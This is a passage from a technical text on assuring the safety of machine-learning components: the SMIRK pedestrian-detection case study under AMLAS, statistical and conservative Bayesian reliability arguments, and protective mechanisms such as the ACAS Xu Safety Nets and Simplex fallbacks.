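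Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, explain how engineers could derive such limits, using a network that detects stop signs:

1. Decide how many signs a car may miss per 1,000 miles, for instance by comparison with a careful and competent human driver.
2. Estimate how many signs it will pass in that distance, which gives the acceptable chance of missing any one sign.
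3. Work out from the camera's frame rate, and from how the car combines successive frames, in what share of frames the network must detect the sign.
4. Work out from the car's speed and braking distance how far away detection must begin.

They conclude that the network must detect a stop sign in 95% of frames within 80 m, but they do not give the numbers for the intermediate steps, so a reader cannot check the 95% any better than SMIRK's 93%.

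They then replace separate limits on missed, false and misplaced signs with a single score, mean average precision, of at least 0.90. To justify this, they propose to show that a detection too inaccurate for the score also breaks the limit on misplaced signs. The safety argument needs the converse, that any model with an adequate score stays within all three limits. An average score doesn't guarantee this, because good results on one measure can make up for bad results on another.

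### Three people in the training data

SMIRK's images look balanced as a whole. The team designed them to resemble Swedish statistics on pedestrians killed by vehicles, but with more women to reduce a possible gender bias. Children make up 12.5% of the pedestrians shown, men 50% and women 37.5%, compared with 12%, 57% and 31% of the Swedish deaths.

But each figure appears in only one data set, so the development data show just three people, all adults in casual or business clothes. Under SMIRK's own completeness requirement, the data must include every type of pedestrian in the operating domain, and AMLAS applies the data requirements to each of the three sets. The development set doesn't meet this requirement because it contains no child and no construction worker. The team kept the figures separate because the images vary so little that a detector tested on a figure from its training data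 might simply have memorised it. With only eight figures, the team could hardly have had both varied training data and unfamiliar test data.

The simulator limits the data further. Nothing appears on the road unless a script puts it there, and apart from moving clouds the scenery barely changes. The car stood still in every scenario that produced images for the data sets. The only non-pedestrian objects, apart from the background, are the five solids. A detector that can tell people from these solids may still brake for a deer or a traffic cone. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator particularly limits the value of negative examples, and they regard how to specify them as an open question.

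The team made a reasonable choice of model, a small version of YOLO that was fast and accurate enough. It kept most of the default settings and recorded its decisions. The team set the detector's confidence threshold, the level above which it reports a pedestrian, to give a false detection rate of 0.1% on development data kept out of training, but the rate was 0.42% on the internal test data. The images used to set the threshold showed the same three people and the same cylinder as the training images, so the team could not tell from them how the detector would respond to spheres and cones.

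### The filter and the construction worker

Engineers from Infotiv, a company that had no part in developing the model, led the verification. Their 208,884 images show only three people and come from fewer than 2,000 scenarios, with consecutive images a tenth of a second apart. The set therefore contains far fewer independent tests than images.

The filter rejected all the solids, as intended. Within 80 m, it cut false detections from 330 to 23. But it also rejected real pedestrians, so misses rose from 210 to 2,972, or nine extra misses for every false detection removed. All the extra misses were within 50 m, where misses rose from 165 to 2,927.

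The results for each group show who was affected:

| Figure | Misses without filter | Misses with filter | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 74 | 87 | 13 |
| Boy | 4,126 | 4,329 | 203 |
| Construction worker | 54 | 2,600 | 2,546 |

The construction worker, the only adult man in the verification set, accounts for 92% of the increase. Each pedestrian figure appears in about a third of the images, so SMIRK missed him in roughly 8.5% of images within 50 m. That exceeds the 7% limit, although the overall rate is well below it. SMIRK's robustness requirements say that it must recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance.

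Borg and colleagues do not discuss this result. They treat the boy as the most difficult case, because the detector often missed him at long range. They show separately that SMIRK meets the main limits for him, but do not do the same for the worker. The result probably arose because the filter had been trained on three people in ordinary clothes, and a man in work clothes differed too much from them. In the internal tests, where the figures wore casual or business casual clothes, the filter added only about 20 misses, so the developers had no warning.

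SMIRK only assists a driver, who remains in control when the filter rejects a pedestrian. This is a fair defence of the trade-off, but it depends on the driver being attentive. Hawkins and colleagues warn developers to take account of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automatic systems. A rejected object also stays rejected, so one mistake can disable automatic braking for the rest of an encounter.

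The independent tests were worthwhile because their figures reveal the weakness. The requirement limits only the average over all pedestrians, so the weakness did not count as a failure. A separate limit for each group would have made it count as one.

Averaging also hides a problem with people at the edge of the image, whom Borg and colleagues call occluded. The detector alone missed the person in 165 of 1,031 such images. With the filter, the misses rose to 226, about a fifth. These images make up around 1% of those at close range, so SMIRK could have missed the person in every one and still met the 7% limit. Yet someone just entering the picture may be stepping into the road. Borg and colleagues record this weakness in their log of expected errors and note that occlusion is a known difficulty for object detectors.

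### How thin data become a hazard

Simon Burton gives a general account of such failures in *A Causal Model of Safety Assurance for Machine Learning* (2022). The operating domain is too complex for anyone to specify completely, so the specification and the training data have gaps. These gaps cause insufficiencies in the trained model, such as a bias against some group. An insufficiency does no harm until a particular situation, called the triggering condition, makes the model produce a wrong output. That output leads to a hazard if nothing else in the machine corrects it.

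SMIRK's difficulty with the construction worker fits this account. The development data showed only three people, so the filter learned too narrow a range of pedestrian appearances. The triggering condition was a man in work clothes within 50 m. The filter rejected him, and SMIRK had no other basis for braking. Engineers could prevent this kind of failure by training on more people, testing each kind of clothing separately, or adding a second way to recognise a pedestrian.

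The account explains why evidence about data belongs in a safety argument, but not how much good data reduce failures. Nobody can calculate how much less often the component would have missed the worker if the training data had shown 30 people instead of three. Good data therefore give reason to expect fewer failures, but only tests can show roughly how many remain.

### Two collisions that counted as passes

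Borg and colleagues tested the installed component by running the complete system in 38 simulated scenarios, 25 with a pedestrian and 13 with a geometric solid. The pedestrian scenarios vary six factors, including the person's appearance, starting point and speed. The team chose 25 of the 2,430 possible combinations, intending to include every pair of values at least once. It then repeated all 38 scenarios with random changes of up to 10%.

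SMIRK never braked for a geometric solid. In all 25 pedestrian scenarios, it sent the brake signal at the first image after the predicted time to collision fell below four seconds, and it avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started 15 m away from a car travelling at 11 m/s (40 km/h), and SMIRK reduced the speed to 3.1 m/s before the impact. In the other, the pedestrian started 20 m away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s (58 km/h), which hit the pedestrian at 15.99 m/s.

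Both scenarios counted as passes because the test was whether SMIRK started to brake. The safety requirement on the whole system is likewise that SMIRK must start emergency braking if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. A system can meet this requirement and still hit someone at almost full speed. For a safety argument, the requirement would have to limit collisions or injuries, and the engineers would then derive the necessary detection distance from that limit.

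The short distance does not fully explain the second collision. At a typical full-braking deceleration of 8 m/s², a car that started to brake 20 m from someone running towards it at 3 m/s would hit them at about 3.4 m/s. SMIRK sent the signal on time, but something probably delayed the effect of the brakes. Tests of the detector alone would not have revealed such a delay, which is a good reason to test the whole machine.

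The scenarios also failed to reveal the filter's problem. The construction worker appeared in four of them, and SMIRK braked for him each time, which is unsurprising if the filter rejects him in fewer than one in ten close images.

The premise about installation is easier to support for SMIRK than for a real car, because the training images, verification images and final tests all come from the same simulator, the only place the system is meant to operate. A real camera gets dirty, and real objects vary in how they reflect radar, whereas every solid object in the simulator had the same simple radar signature. RISE, the Swedish research institute that maintains the software, forbids any use in real vehicles (*SMIRK*, project page). It also assumes without evidence that the rest of the development meets ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety. Borg and colleagues expect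 that most of SMIRK's requirements would carry over to a real car, and that the work on data and deployment would change the most.

### What later work has added

Paterson and colleagues have revised the deployment stage since 2021. Developers now log every assumption they made about the hardware, software and inputs, and check each one on the real machine. For example, a car's computer may need a compressed version of the network with less precise weights. The compressed network may perform worse, so the developers have to repeat the verification tests on it.

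The revised argument also requires monitoring the component's performance throughout its life, as well as any changes that could make its requirements unsuitable. For example, during the deployment of an AI system that helps diagnose prostate cancer, staff found that the system could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue on its map. The designers had not anticipated this hazard, so the staff revisited the original hazard analysis.

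Hawkins, one of the inventors of AMLAS, has also applied it with colleagues to a wildfire alert system. Another project applied it to the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and drugs for patients with sepsis. Defining the scope and safety requirements was a major challenge in that project. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work out together which treatments would be unsafe and how the model could contribute to them. SMIRK's borrowed 93% figure suggests this step is also difficult in much simpler settings.

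SMIRK shows that people other than the method's inventors can follow it, but these applications do not show that the method makes components safer. Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating how well it works. The open questions they list include how to define precise measures for safety requirements and how to justify the four data properties on safety grounds. Burton's account also leaves the second question open.

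They also clarify that verification data need not be balanced or complete, and should contain more than the usual share of difficult cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. Such a set is good for finding weaknesses, but the failure rate on it may be much higher than in ordinary use. The SMIRK team spaced the pedestrians' speeds, angles and distances evenly in its verification images, without regard to how often each occurs on real roads, so the miss rate of 3.2% is an average over a grid of scenarios. Estimating how often SMIRK would miss people in use would also require its operating profile, which is how often each kind of encounter happens.

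## Arguing from failure rates in tests

A statistical argument can supply a limit on failures derived from acceptable harm and an estimate of how often the component would fail in use, both of which the SMIRK case lacked. Engineers first work out how often the component can fail while the whole machine remains acceptably safe. They then use tests to show, with a stated level of confidence, that it fails less often than that. The conclusion follows only if the tests resemble real use and are independent of one another, each result was judged correctly, and the tested model is the one that goes into service.

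### From harm per hour to misses per emergency

In an invented example, a car's camera unit brakes when a person is in the car's path. The maker and the approver accept at most one harmful event from missed people per million hours of driving, and such an emergency arises once every 100 hours. The rate of harmful events is

*H* = *E* × *m* × *u*,

where *E* is the number of emergencies per hour, *m* is the probability that the unit misses the person, and *u* is the share of misses that the driver fails to correct. Here *H* may be at most 10⁻⁶ and *E* is 0.01. If the driver catches 99% of the misses, *u* is 0.01, and *m* may be as high as 10⁻², or one miss in 100 emergencies. Without a driver, *u* is 1, and the limit on *m* is 10⁻⁴, or one miss in 10,000.

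Counting on the driver relaxes the requirement a hundredfold, so the 99% figure needs evidence too. It must hold for the emergencies that the unit misses, which may be unusually hard for drivers, since fog and darkness affect both eyes and cameras. If drivers catch only 90% of those cases, the limit drops to one miss in 1,000. In *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) describe the same difficulty for any machine with two protective channels. They write that a hard case is likely to defeat both, and that setting a target for each channel is still an open problem.

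Real machines can cause harm in more than one way. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) traced the ways a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and tanks could do so. They considered what would happen if data passed within the vehicle were wrong, late or missing. For example, a wrong label for an object can cause the path planner to route the vehicle too close to a pipe. A fault tree joins such chains of events with "and" and "or" gates, and engineers can use it to work back from an acceptable probability of the final event to a limit on wrong labels. The acceptable probability was hard to set. Dong and colleagues recommend using the record of human divers and remote operators as a benchmark, but the industry may not have collected that record.

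### Counting tests without a failure

If a component fails with probability *p* on each independent test, it passes *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual approach is to choose *n* so that a component exactly at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of a clean record:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up.

For the car with a driver, *p* is 0.01 and *n* is 299. For the car without one, *p* is 0.0001 and *n* is 29,956. A good approximation for *n* is 3/*p*.

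Engineers call the result "95% confidence". *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) explains that this means only that a component worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of producing such a clean record. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the component is within the limit.

This test often fails components that meet the requirement. A unit that misses one person in 200, half the permitted rate, has a 22% chance of passing all 299 tests. Even a unit that misses one in 1,000 fails about a quarter of the time. Designers can decide in advance to allow one miss, but they then need 473 tests.

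Designers also cannot easily wait for emergencies to occur naturally. At one emergency per 100 hours of driving, 299 emergencies take about 30,000 hours, and 29,956 take 3 million hours, or 342 years for a single car driving day and night. Designers therefore stage or simulate emergencies. At ten seconds each, a simulator can run 29,956 emergencies in three and a half days. But the result applies only to simulated emergencies, so the safety argument needs separate evidence that the simulator's images and people are realistic enough.

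### Why very low rates are out of reach

Aircraft controls have to meet far stricter limits. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) considers a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, which means one failure in 10¹⁰ hours on average. Waiting for one failure in testing would take an average of 1,141,550 years with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel.

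Butler and Finelli also examined the possible shortcut of repairing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the falling failure rate. They fitted such a trend to six experimental programs. For one program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Systems that rarely have to act are an exception if engineers can test them much faster than real time. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 1.3 years. Engineers can test for missed people this way, because the tests can skip the 100 hours between emergencies. Needless braking can happen at any moment, so tests for it can't skip those hours. To show that the unit brakes needlessly less than once in a million hours, its maker would need about 3 million hours of driving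 with no needless braking.

The same arithmetic applies to whole cars. In 2013, human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. In a study that Zhao, Robu and colleagues use for comparison, the RAND Corporation calculated that a driverless car would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

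Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini studied the same problem in 1993. Littlewood's later survey, *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, finds that the reliability levels anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". This is because someone who starts by treating every failure probability as equally likely, and then sees *n* clean tests, should expect another *n* clean tests with probability (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1), which is just over 1/2 when *n* is large. Testing alone can therefore support a limit like one miss in 100, or with effort one in 10,000, but not one failure in a billion hours.

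### Giving credit for earlier evidence

The calculation with 29,956 tests leaves out everything the assessor knew beforehand, such as how the designers built and trained the model. Bayesian inference can include this knowledge. The assessor first assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, which forms the prior. The test results then raise the probability of the rates that make those results likely and lower the probability of the others, which gives the posterior. An approver can use the posterior to find the probability that the component meets its limit.

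Few assessors can justify a probability for every possible failure rate, though. They often pick a convenient curve instead, and Zhao and colleagues warn that when tests produce few or no failures, the unjustified details of that curve can decide the result. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this. The assessor states only a confidence *t* that the failure probability is at most some small value *e*. Many priors agree with this statement, and the method uses the one that is least favourable to the claim. For the claim that the failure probability is at most *p*, with *p* greater than *e*, that prior has two parts:

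- The probability *t* sits exactly at *e*, because among the good rates this one makes a clean record least likely.
- The remaining 1 − *t* sits just above *p*, because among the bad rates this one makes a clean record most likely.

Nothing lies between *e* and *p*, since any probability there would support the claim. After *n* clean tests, the confidence in the claim is at least

*t*(1 − *e*)ⁿ / [*t*(1 − *e*)ⁿ + (1 − *t*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

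For the driverless car, *p* is 10⁻⁴. Suppose that *e* is 10⁻⁵, a tenth of the limit, and that the unit passes 10,000 tests. A unit with failure rate *e* would pass them all with probability 0.905, and a unit with failure rate *p* would do so with probability 0.368. An assessor who starts with *t* = 0.9 ends with about 96% confidence, and one who starts with *t* = 0.5 ends with about 71%.

In both cases, the tests multiply the odds in favour of the claim by 0.905/0.368, or about 2.5. The first assessor's final confidence came mostly from the prior, which was already 90%, and the 10,000 tests added only six percentage points.

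A strong prior can therefore replace a lot of testing, while a weak one increases the amount needed. The table shows how much testing is needed for 95% confidence. The driving figures are from Zhao and colleagues, whose prior concerns cars 100 times safer than human drivers.

| Starting point | Clean emergencies for the braking unit | Fatality-free miles to match human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Classical test, no prior | 29,956 | 275 million |
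| 90% confidence in the much better rate | about 8,300 | 69 million |
| 10% confidence in the much better rate | about 57,100 | 476 million |

The method cannot support a claim that the failure rate is below *e*, however many tests the component then passes, because the assessor gave no reason to think that the rate might be lower.

Being cautious about the prior can greatly increase the number of tests required. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) considered the claim that software has about a 99% probability of handling its next 46 demands without failure. Under a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability as equally likely, 4,602 failure-free demands are enough to support the claim. They then kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rates, and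 assumed the worst case within each range. This raised the requirement to 46,861. The difference of about 42,000 tests is due entirely to the shape of the uniform prior within those ranges, even though that prior looks neutral.

A failure during testing can do even more damage. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) analyses a safety monitor that can either miss a danger or raise a false alarm. Suppose the assessor can justify only a lower limit on the sum of the two error rates. If the log shows one false alarm, the least favourable prior is one in which a good monitor never raises false alarms. The alarm then rules out a good monitor, so confidence falls to zero and no amount of clean operation restores it. If the log records only "one failure", the same method requires a finite number of further clean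 runs to restore confidence, so a less detailed log makes the monitor look better. Confidence can also recover with the detailed log if the assessor has evidence that even good monitors occasionally make each kind of error. A result of zero probably reflects how little the assessor could justify in advance more than how bad the monitor is, but it is a good reason to log missed dangers and false alarms separately.

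### What could justify the prior

The prior in the worked example is a bold claim, because an assessor with *t* = 0.9 is 90% sure, before the acceptance tests begin, that the unit misses at most one person in 100,000. Zhao, Banks and colleagues propose to base such confidence on evidence from development. They split a network's error rate into three parts: the error that even the best possible classifier would make on the task, the extra error due to the chosen type of network, and the extra error due to imperfect training. Good work at each stage of development should reduce the last two. As with SMIRK's training data, however, nobody can calculate by how much, so this evidence does not yield a value for *t*.

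Another option is to question experts in a structured way, as American regulators did in nuclear risk assessments when they lacked data. Salako and Muhammad describe methods in which experts say how surprised they would be by various outcomes. In their view, these methods are meant to make judgements transparent and less biased, since no prior is objectively correct. They therefore recommend repeating the calculation with every value of *t* that remains defensible. For the braking unit after 10,000 tests, values of *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 give results from 71% to 96%, so an approver who requires 95% would have to refuse.

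The best candidates for a strong prior are simple safety mechanisms that contain no machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify them by conventional means. Verifying such a mechanism justifies confidence in the car, but not in its neural network. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) notes that machine learning rules out most of the established ways of gaining assurance, which makes operational tests more important. Losing those methods also removes most of the grounds for a strong prior. In 2019, Zhao, Robu and colleagues said that supporting strong enough priors for driverless cars was an unsolved problem, and later work on conservative inference does not solve it for a neural network on its own.

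### Weighting errors by how often each situation occurs

A component's failure probability depends partly on how people use it. Suppose the braking unit misses 0.1% of people by day and 5% at night. If a tenth of braking emergencies happen at night, it misses 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59% overall, which is within the 1% limit for a car with a driver. For a nurse who works night shifts and has half of her braking emergencies at night, the same unit misses 2.55%.

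Dong and colleagues extend this sum from two situations to many small regions of the input space, called cells. The failure probability is

λ = Σ Opᵢ × λᵢ,

where Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell *i*, taken from the operating profile, and λᵢ is the error rate within that cell. They estimate it in four steps.

1. They measure the smallest distance between any two examples with different labels and make the cells smaller than that, so that each cell should contain only one correct label.
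2. They estimate the operating profile by smoothing the collected examples into a continuous distribution.
3. They draw random inputs from each cell and count the network's errors. If a cell contains no labelled example, they take the label that the network itself gives most often there. If it contains examples with conflicting labels, they set its error rate to 1.
4. They add up the weighted error rates and calculate an upper bound from the uncertainty of the estimates.

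In their demonstration, a network had to sort points in a square into two classes. With the square divided into 250 × 250 cells, the estimated failure probability was 0.49%. The unweighted average over the cells was lower, at 0.30%, because the network's errors lay near the boundary between the classes, where inputs were also most common. The network's error rate on ordinary test points was 1.8%.

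The method assumes that the data are a fair sample of real use. If so, the ordinary test error is already an unbiased estimate of the same probability, yet it is almost four times as high as that last figure. One likely cause is the treatment of empty cells. The method takes the reference label for these cells from the network's own vote, so if the network is wrong throughout a cell, the wrong label becomes the reference and the method counts no errors there. The upper bound, which exceeds the estimate by less than 0.001 percentage points, doesn't allow for such mistakes.

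The space of possible images has too many cells to check, so Dong and colleagues compressed each image to a few numbers, estimated the operating profile from those, and tested random variations around a sample of images. They applied this method to MNIST handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, using networks trained either normally or adversarially (on images altered to cause mistakes).

| Data and training | Error on test images | Estimated failure probability per input |
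|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10, normal | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 16.28% | 9.7% |

For photographs, the normally trained network makes about half as many errors on test images as the other network, but its estimated failure probability is three times as high. The estimate depends heavily on how the network handles random changes to every pixel. Dong and colleagues assume that all such changes within a cell are equally likely, but few cameras produce noise like that. An approver should probably treat the estimate as evidence of robustness and measure the failure rate on new images from real use.

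Dong and colleagues' case studies support this. For the underwater vehicle, which had to recognise six kinds of object, adversarial training lowered the estimated failure probability but modestly reduced accuracy. For a small wheeled robot that recognised five traffic signs, it cut the detector's average precision on test images from 0.99 to 0.80, and they warn that such a loss can make the detector less reliable overall. They also assessed CORONET, a tool that predicts how severe COVID-19 will be in patients with cancer. Their estimate agreed with the result from 100,000 plain random samples, which is a useful check on the sampling.

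### Adding checks made during operation

Test results can also be combined with evidence about what happens in service. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) does this for a component that recognises stop signs on public streets in Germany. The required confidence that the component misses a sign without warning in at most 0.2% of cases is 99.99%. To meet this requirement with 100,000 test images of stop signs, it has to miss fewer than 149.

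They then account for three aspects of operation. The car may leave the operating domain, for instance by crossing into France, and they assume that the component always fails there. They put the chance of leaving the domain at 0.05%, using fleet data and expert judgement. On the other hand, a runtime monitor flags some of the misses so that the car can slow down or hand over to the driver. In their example, it flags 85 of about 200 misses, which supports a detection rate of at least 30%. Finally, a satellite positioning check detects most trips abroad.

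| What the argument includes | Miss rate that tests must rule out, perfect labels | The same, if one label in 1,000 is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| Also use outside the operating domain | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Also the runtime monitor | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| Also the positioning check | 0.25% | 0.15% |

The checks more than make up for use abroad, so a component may pass even if it would fail on test evidence alone. Kläs and colleagues recommend general detectors of out-of-distribution inputs but give them no numerical credit, because nobody has a representative sample of everything outside the operating domain.

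A better network makes it harder to claim credit for the runtime monitor, because it leaves fewer misses on which to test the monitor. If the network had missed only ten signs and the monitor had flagged all ten, the designers could have claimed a detection rate of just 40% at the same level of confidence.

Wrong labels have the largest effect in the table. Kläs and colleagues assume the worst case, in which every wrong label hides a miss. One wrong label in 1,000 then reduces the permitted number of misses from fewer than 149 to fewer than 64. For the braking unit without a driver, one wrong label in 10,000 would use up the whole limit, and no test result could show that the unit met it. Needless braking is even harder to label, because when the car brakes and nobody gets hurt, the braking may have been unnecessary or may have prevented an injury. Salako and Muhammad note that engineers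 have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, usually in simulation. The calculations in their paper leave out the uncertainty that this adds.

### Frames, seasons and software updates

Consecutive video frames, like SMIRK's verification images, are not independent tests. At ten frames a second, ten three-second emergencies produce 300 frames, one more than the 299 tests that the car with a driver needs, but they count as only ten tests. Dong and colleagues avoid this overcounting by counting only the frame in which an object first becomes large enough to recognise.

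Separate emergencies can be linked too. Suppose that detector A fails at random, once in 100,000 runs. Detector B fails half the time, perhaps because it cannot cope with snow, but its good and bad spells each last 10 million runs on average. The probability of a million clean runs in a row is about 0.00005 for A and about 0.45 for B. An assessor who cannot rule out B should therefore suspect it more as the clean record gets longer. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) proves that when the other evidence is weak, failure-free runs eventually undermine a conservative assessor's confidence. In 2020, Zhao, Banks and colleagues reported a belief that dependence between tests hardly matters when failures are rare, but according to Salako and Muhammad, later analyses found that small departures from independence can have a significant effect. Designers can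 reduce the problem by spreading tests over seasons, places and times of day, and reporting results for each.

The operating profile can also change after the tests, as it would if the nurse bought the car from someone who drove only by day. Zhao, Banks and colleagues count such changes as a major challenge for every argument from field experience. A maker can guard against this by limiting the failure rate in each important condition, such as night driving, instead of relying on an average, but each condition then needs its own 299 tests.

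Retraining raises a similar problem, because it may change the network's response to any input. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) therefore requires test evidence from the same software version as the claim, and at least some road testing of every version. A trend of improvement over earlier versions is not enough because, as Zhao, Robu and colleagues point out, the latest change may have made the system much worse, and the trend would not show this until the next failure.

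A maker who repairs a fault after a failure should still count that failure. Littlewood and David Wright showed in 1997 that keeping it in the count and assuming that the repair achieved nothing is more cautious than starting again with a clean record. In the example with 46 future demands and a uniform prior, one failure raises the number of test demands required from 4,602 to 9,229. Newer forms of conservative inference give some credit for the old version's record, but only if the assessor can justify confidence that the new version is an improvement. Without that justification, the maker of the driverless car has to repeat all 29,956 emergencies after each retraining.

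## Arguing from the system around the component

A maker who cannot show that a neural network rarely fails can try to show that its failures do no harm, because something simpler and better understood catches them. The argument has four premises:

1. The protective mechanism catches the network failures that could cause harm.
2. It rarely fails on the same occasions as the network.
3. The machine has a safe state, and the mechanism gets it there in time.
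4. Needless interventions do not create an unacceptable hazard of their own.

Engineers build this protection in four main ways:

| Design | What protects the machine | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Correction of known errors | Stored answers for the inputs on which the network is wrong | Someone knows the right answer for every input |
| Runtime monitor with a fallback | A simple controller that takes over near a dangerous state | Engineers can define that state, and sensors can measure it |
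| Out-of-distribution detection | A check for inputs unlike the training data | The network's errors occur mostly on unfamiliar inputs |
| Redundant dissimilar channels | A second system, built differently | The two systems rarely make the same mistake |

### A Safety Net for ACAS Xu

Correcting known errors suits ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, because the system's original table gives the right advice for every state on a grid. In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) used a network for most encounters and an extract of the table, called a Safety Net, for the rest.

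1. They trained the network on the whole table and tested it on the same data. Memorising the training data is normally a fault, but here it is the aim.
2. They divided the space of encounters into boxes whose corners are neighbouring table entries.
3. For each box, they tried to prove that the network's advice anywhere inside matches the table's advice at one of the corners. A fast tool based on abstract interpretation went first, and slower solvers, including the Reluplex algorithm of Katz and colleagues, handled the boxes it left undecided.
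4. They stored the table's entries for every box without a proof. In flight, a small module checks whether the current encounter falls in a stored box. If so, the system uses the table entries, and otherwise it uses the network.

A failed proof therefore costs memory, not safety. The two networks they selected agreed with the table on 95.4% and 95.8% of its entries.

The study covered 304,000 boxes, all for encounters in which the aircraft have already lost vertical separation and fly at fixed speeds of 438 and 414 feet per second. Damour and colleagues chose these speeds because they are usually, but not always, the worst case. Covering every pair of speeds in the table would take 121 times as many boxes, or about 37 million.

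An agreement rate of 95% can also hide many errors where they matter most. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) compared five of the widely used ACAS Xu networks with the table. The networks matched it on 92% to 99% of the states where the right advice is "clear of conflict", but on only 57% to 70% of those where the aircraft has to turn. Without a Safety Net, those networks would give the wrong advice in 30% to 43% of the states that require a turn.

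In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues at DLR, the German Aerospace Center, published Safety Nets for two simplified open-source systems: HCAS, which advises on turns, and VCAS, which advises on climbs and descents. They ran the networks on every grid state and stored the correct advice wherever a network was wrong, instead of proving agreement over boxes.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid states | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
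| States on which the networks are right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The two totals are about 860 and 18 times smaller than the 4 GiB given for a system based only on tables, and both fit on current aircraft computers.

This comparison makes the method look better than it is, because HCAS and VCAS are much smaller problems than the real systems. HCAS fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second. Its table has 53,792 states for each combination of previous advice and time to closest approach, and Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion. The HCAS and VCAS grids are so small that they hardly need compressing. A plain array with one byte of advice per state would take 2.1 MiB for HCAS and 34.8 MiB for VCAS, less than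 either Safety Net. It would give the same guarantee without a neural network.

For the larger ACAS Xu tables, Boniol and colleagues also manage without a network. They use binary decision diagrams, which reach the advice through a series of yes-or-no questions and merge identical branches. Each diagram takes 1.8 to 2.8 MB and reproduces all the advice in a 944 MB table. The diagrams omit the scores behind the advice, which ACAS Xu needs when several aircraft approach at once. The HCAS and VCAS Safety Nets omit them too, so an approver could reasonably ask why a network is needed.

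### Between the grid points

Real encounters rarely fall on a grid point. Suppose the grid has entries for distances of 3,000 and 4,000 feet, and the intruder is 3,400 feet away. The proof by Damour and colleagues covers the whole box between grid points, including every distance from 3,000 to 4,000 feet. The guarantee is somewhat loose, because in about 13% of boxes the corners have different advice, and the network may then give any of the advice found at the corners.

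The DLR system rounds each encounter to the nearest grid point, so an encounter at 3,400 feet gets the advice for 3,000 feet. The exhaustive check guarantees that this is the table's advice for 3,000 feet, but not that it is good advice at 3,400. HCAS has an entry for every 9 degrees of bearing, so rounding can change the bearing by up to 4.5 degrees, which shifts an intruder 15,000 feet away almost 1,200 feet sideways. Christensen and colleagues leave proofs over continuous regions to future work and point out that the original systems interpolate between entries instead of rounding.

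### The table as the specification

The certification argument for a Safety Net is that the authorities have accepted the table as correct and the combined system gives the table's advice at every grid point, so the system is as safe as the table at those points. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers to bound how much worse a network may perform on new inputs than on the ones they tested. Statistical bounds on this gap are usually too loose to be useful for large networks. With a Safety Net there are no new inputs, so the gap is zero. A poor network makes the stored extract bigger, but the argument still holds.

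*Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues, 2022) sets out the argument for ACAS Xu using patterns based on a draft aviation standard. The safety case of Damour and colleagues has 120 elements, including the defeater that agreement with the table may not be enough. Damour and colleagues answer this defeater with simulated encounters that compare the new design with the original.

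The defeater matters because the whole argument depends on the table. Boniol and colleagues checked the ten properties from the Reluplex study on the table itself and found that four fail for at least one previous advisory. For example, after a weak turn the table sometimes advises a strong turn even though the aircraft are far apart vertically. Either the property or the table is wrong, and a Safety Net would reproduce any mistakes in the table.

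None of this applies to a network that processes camera images, because no table lists the right answer for every image. Nobody could check a network against such a table anyway, since there are 256²⁷⁰⁴ possible greyscale images of even 52 by 52 pixels. Engineers who cannot correct a camera network's errors have to limit the consequences of those errors.

### A simple controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture runs a controller that performs well but is hard to verify, and may contain a neural network, alongside a simple, cautious controller that has been thoroughly verified. Jackson and colleagues describe how engineers decide when to switch between them. The engineers define a safe region of states, which excludes collisions, and within it a smaller recovery region, from which the simple controller can always keep the machine safe. The simple controller takes over at the edge of the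 recovery region. The Boeing 777 uses a similar scheme, with a backup based on the control laws of the older 747.

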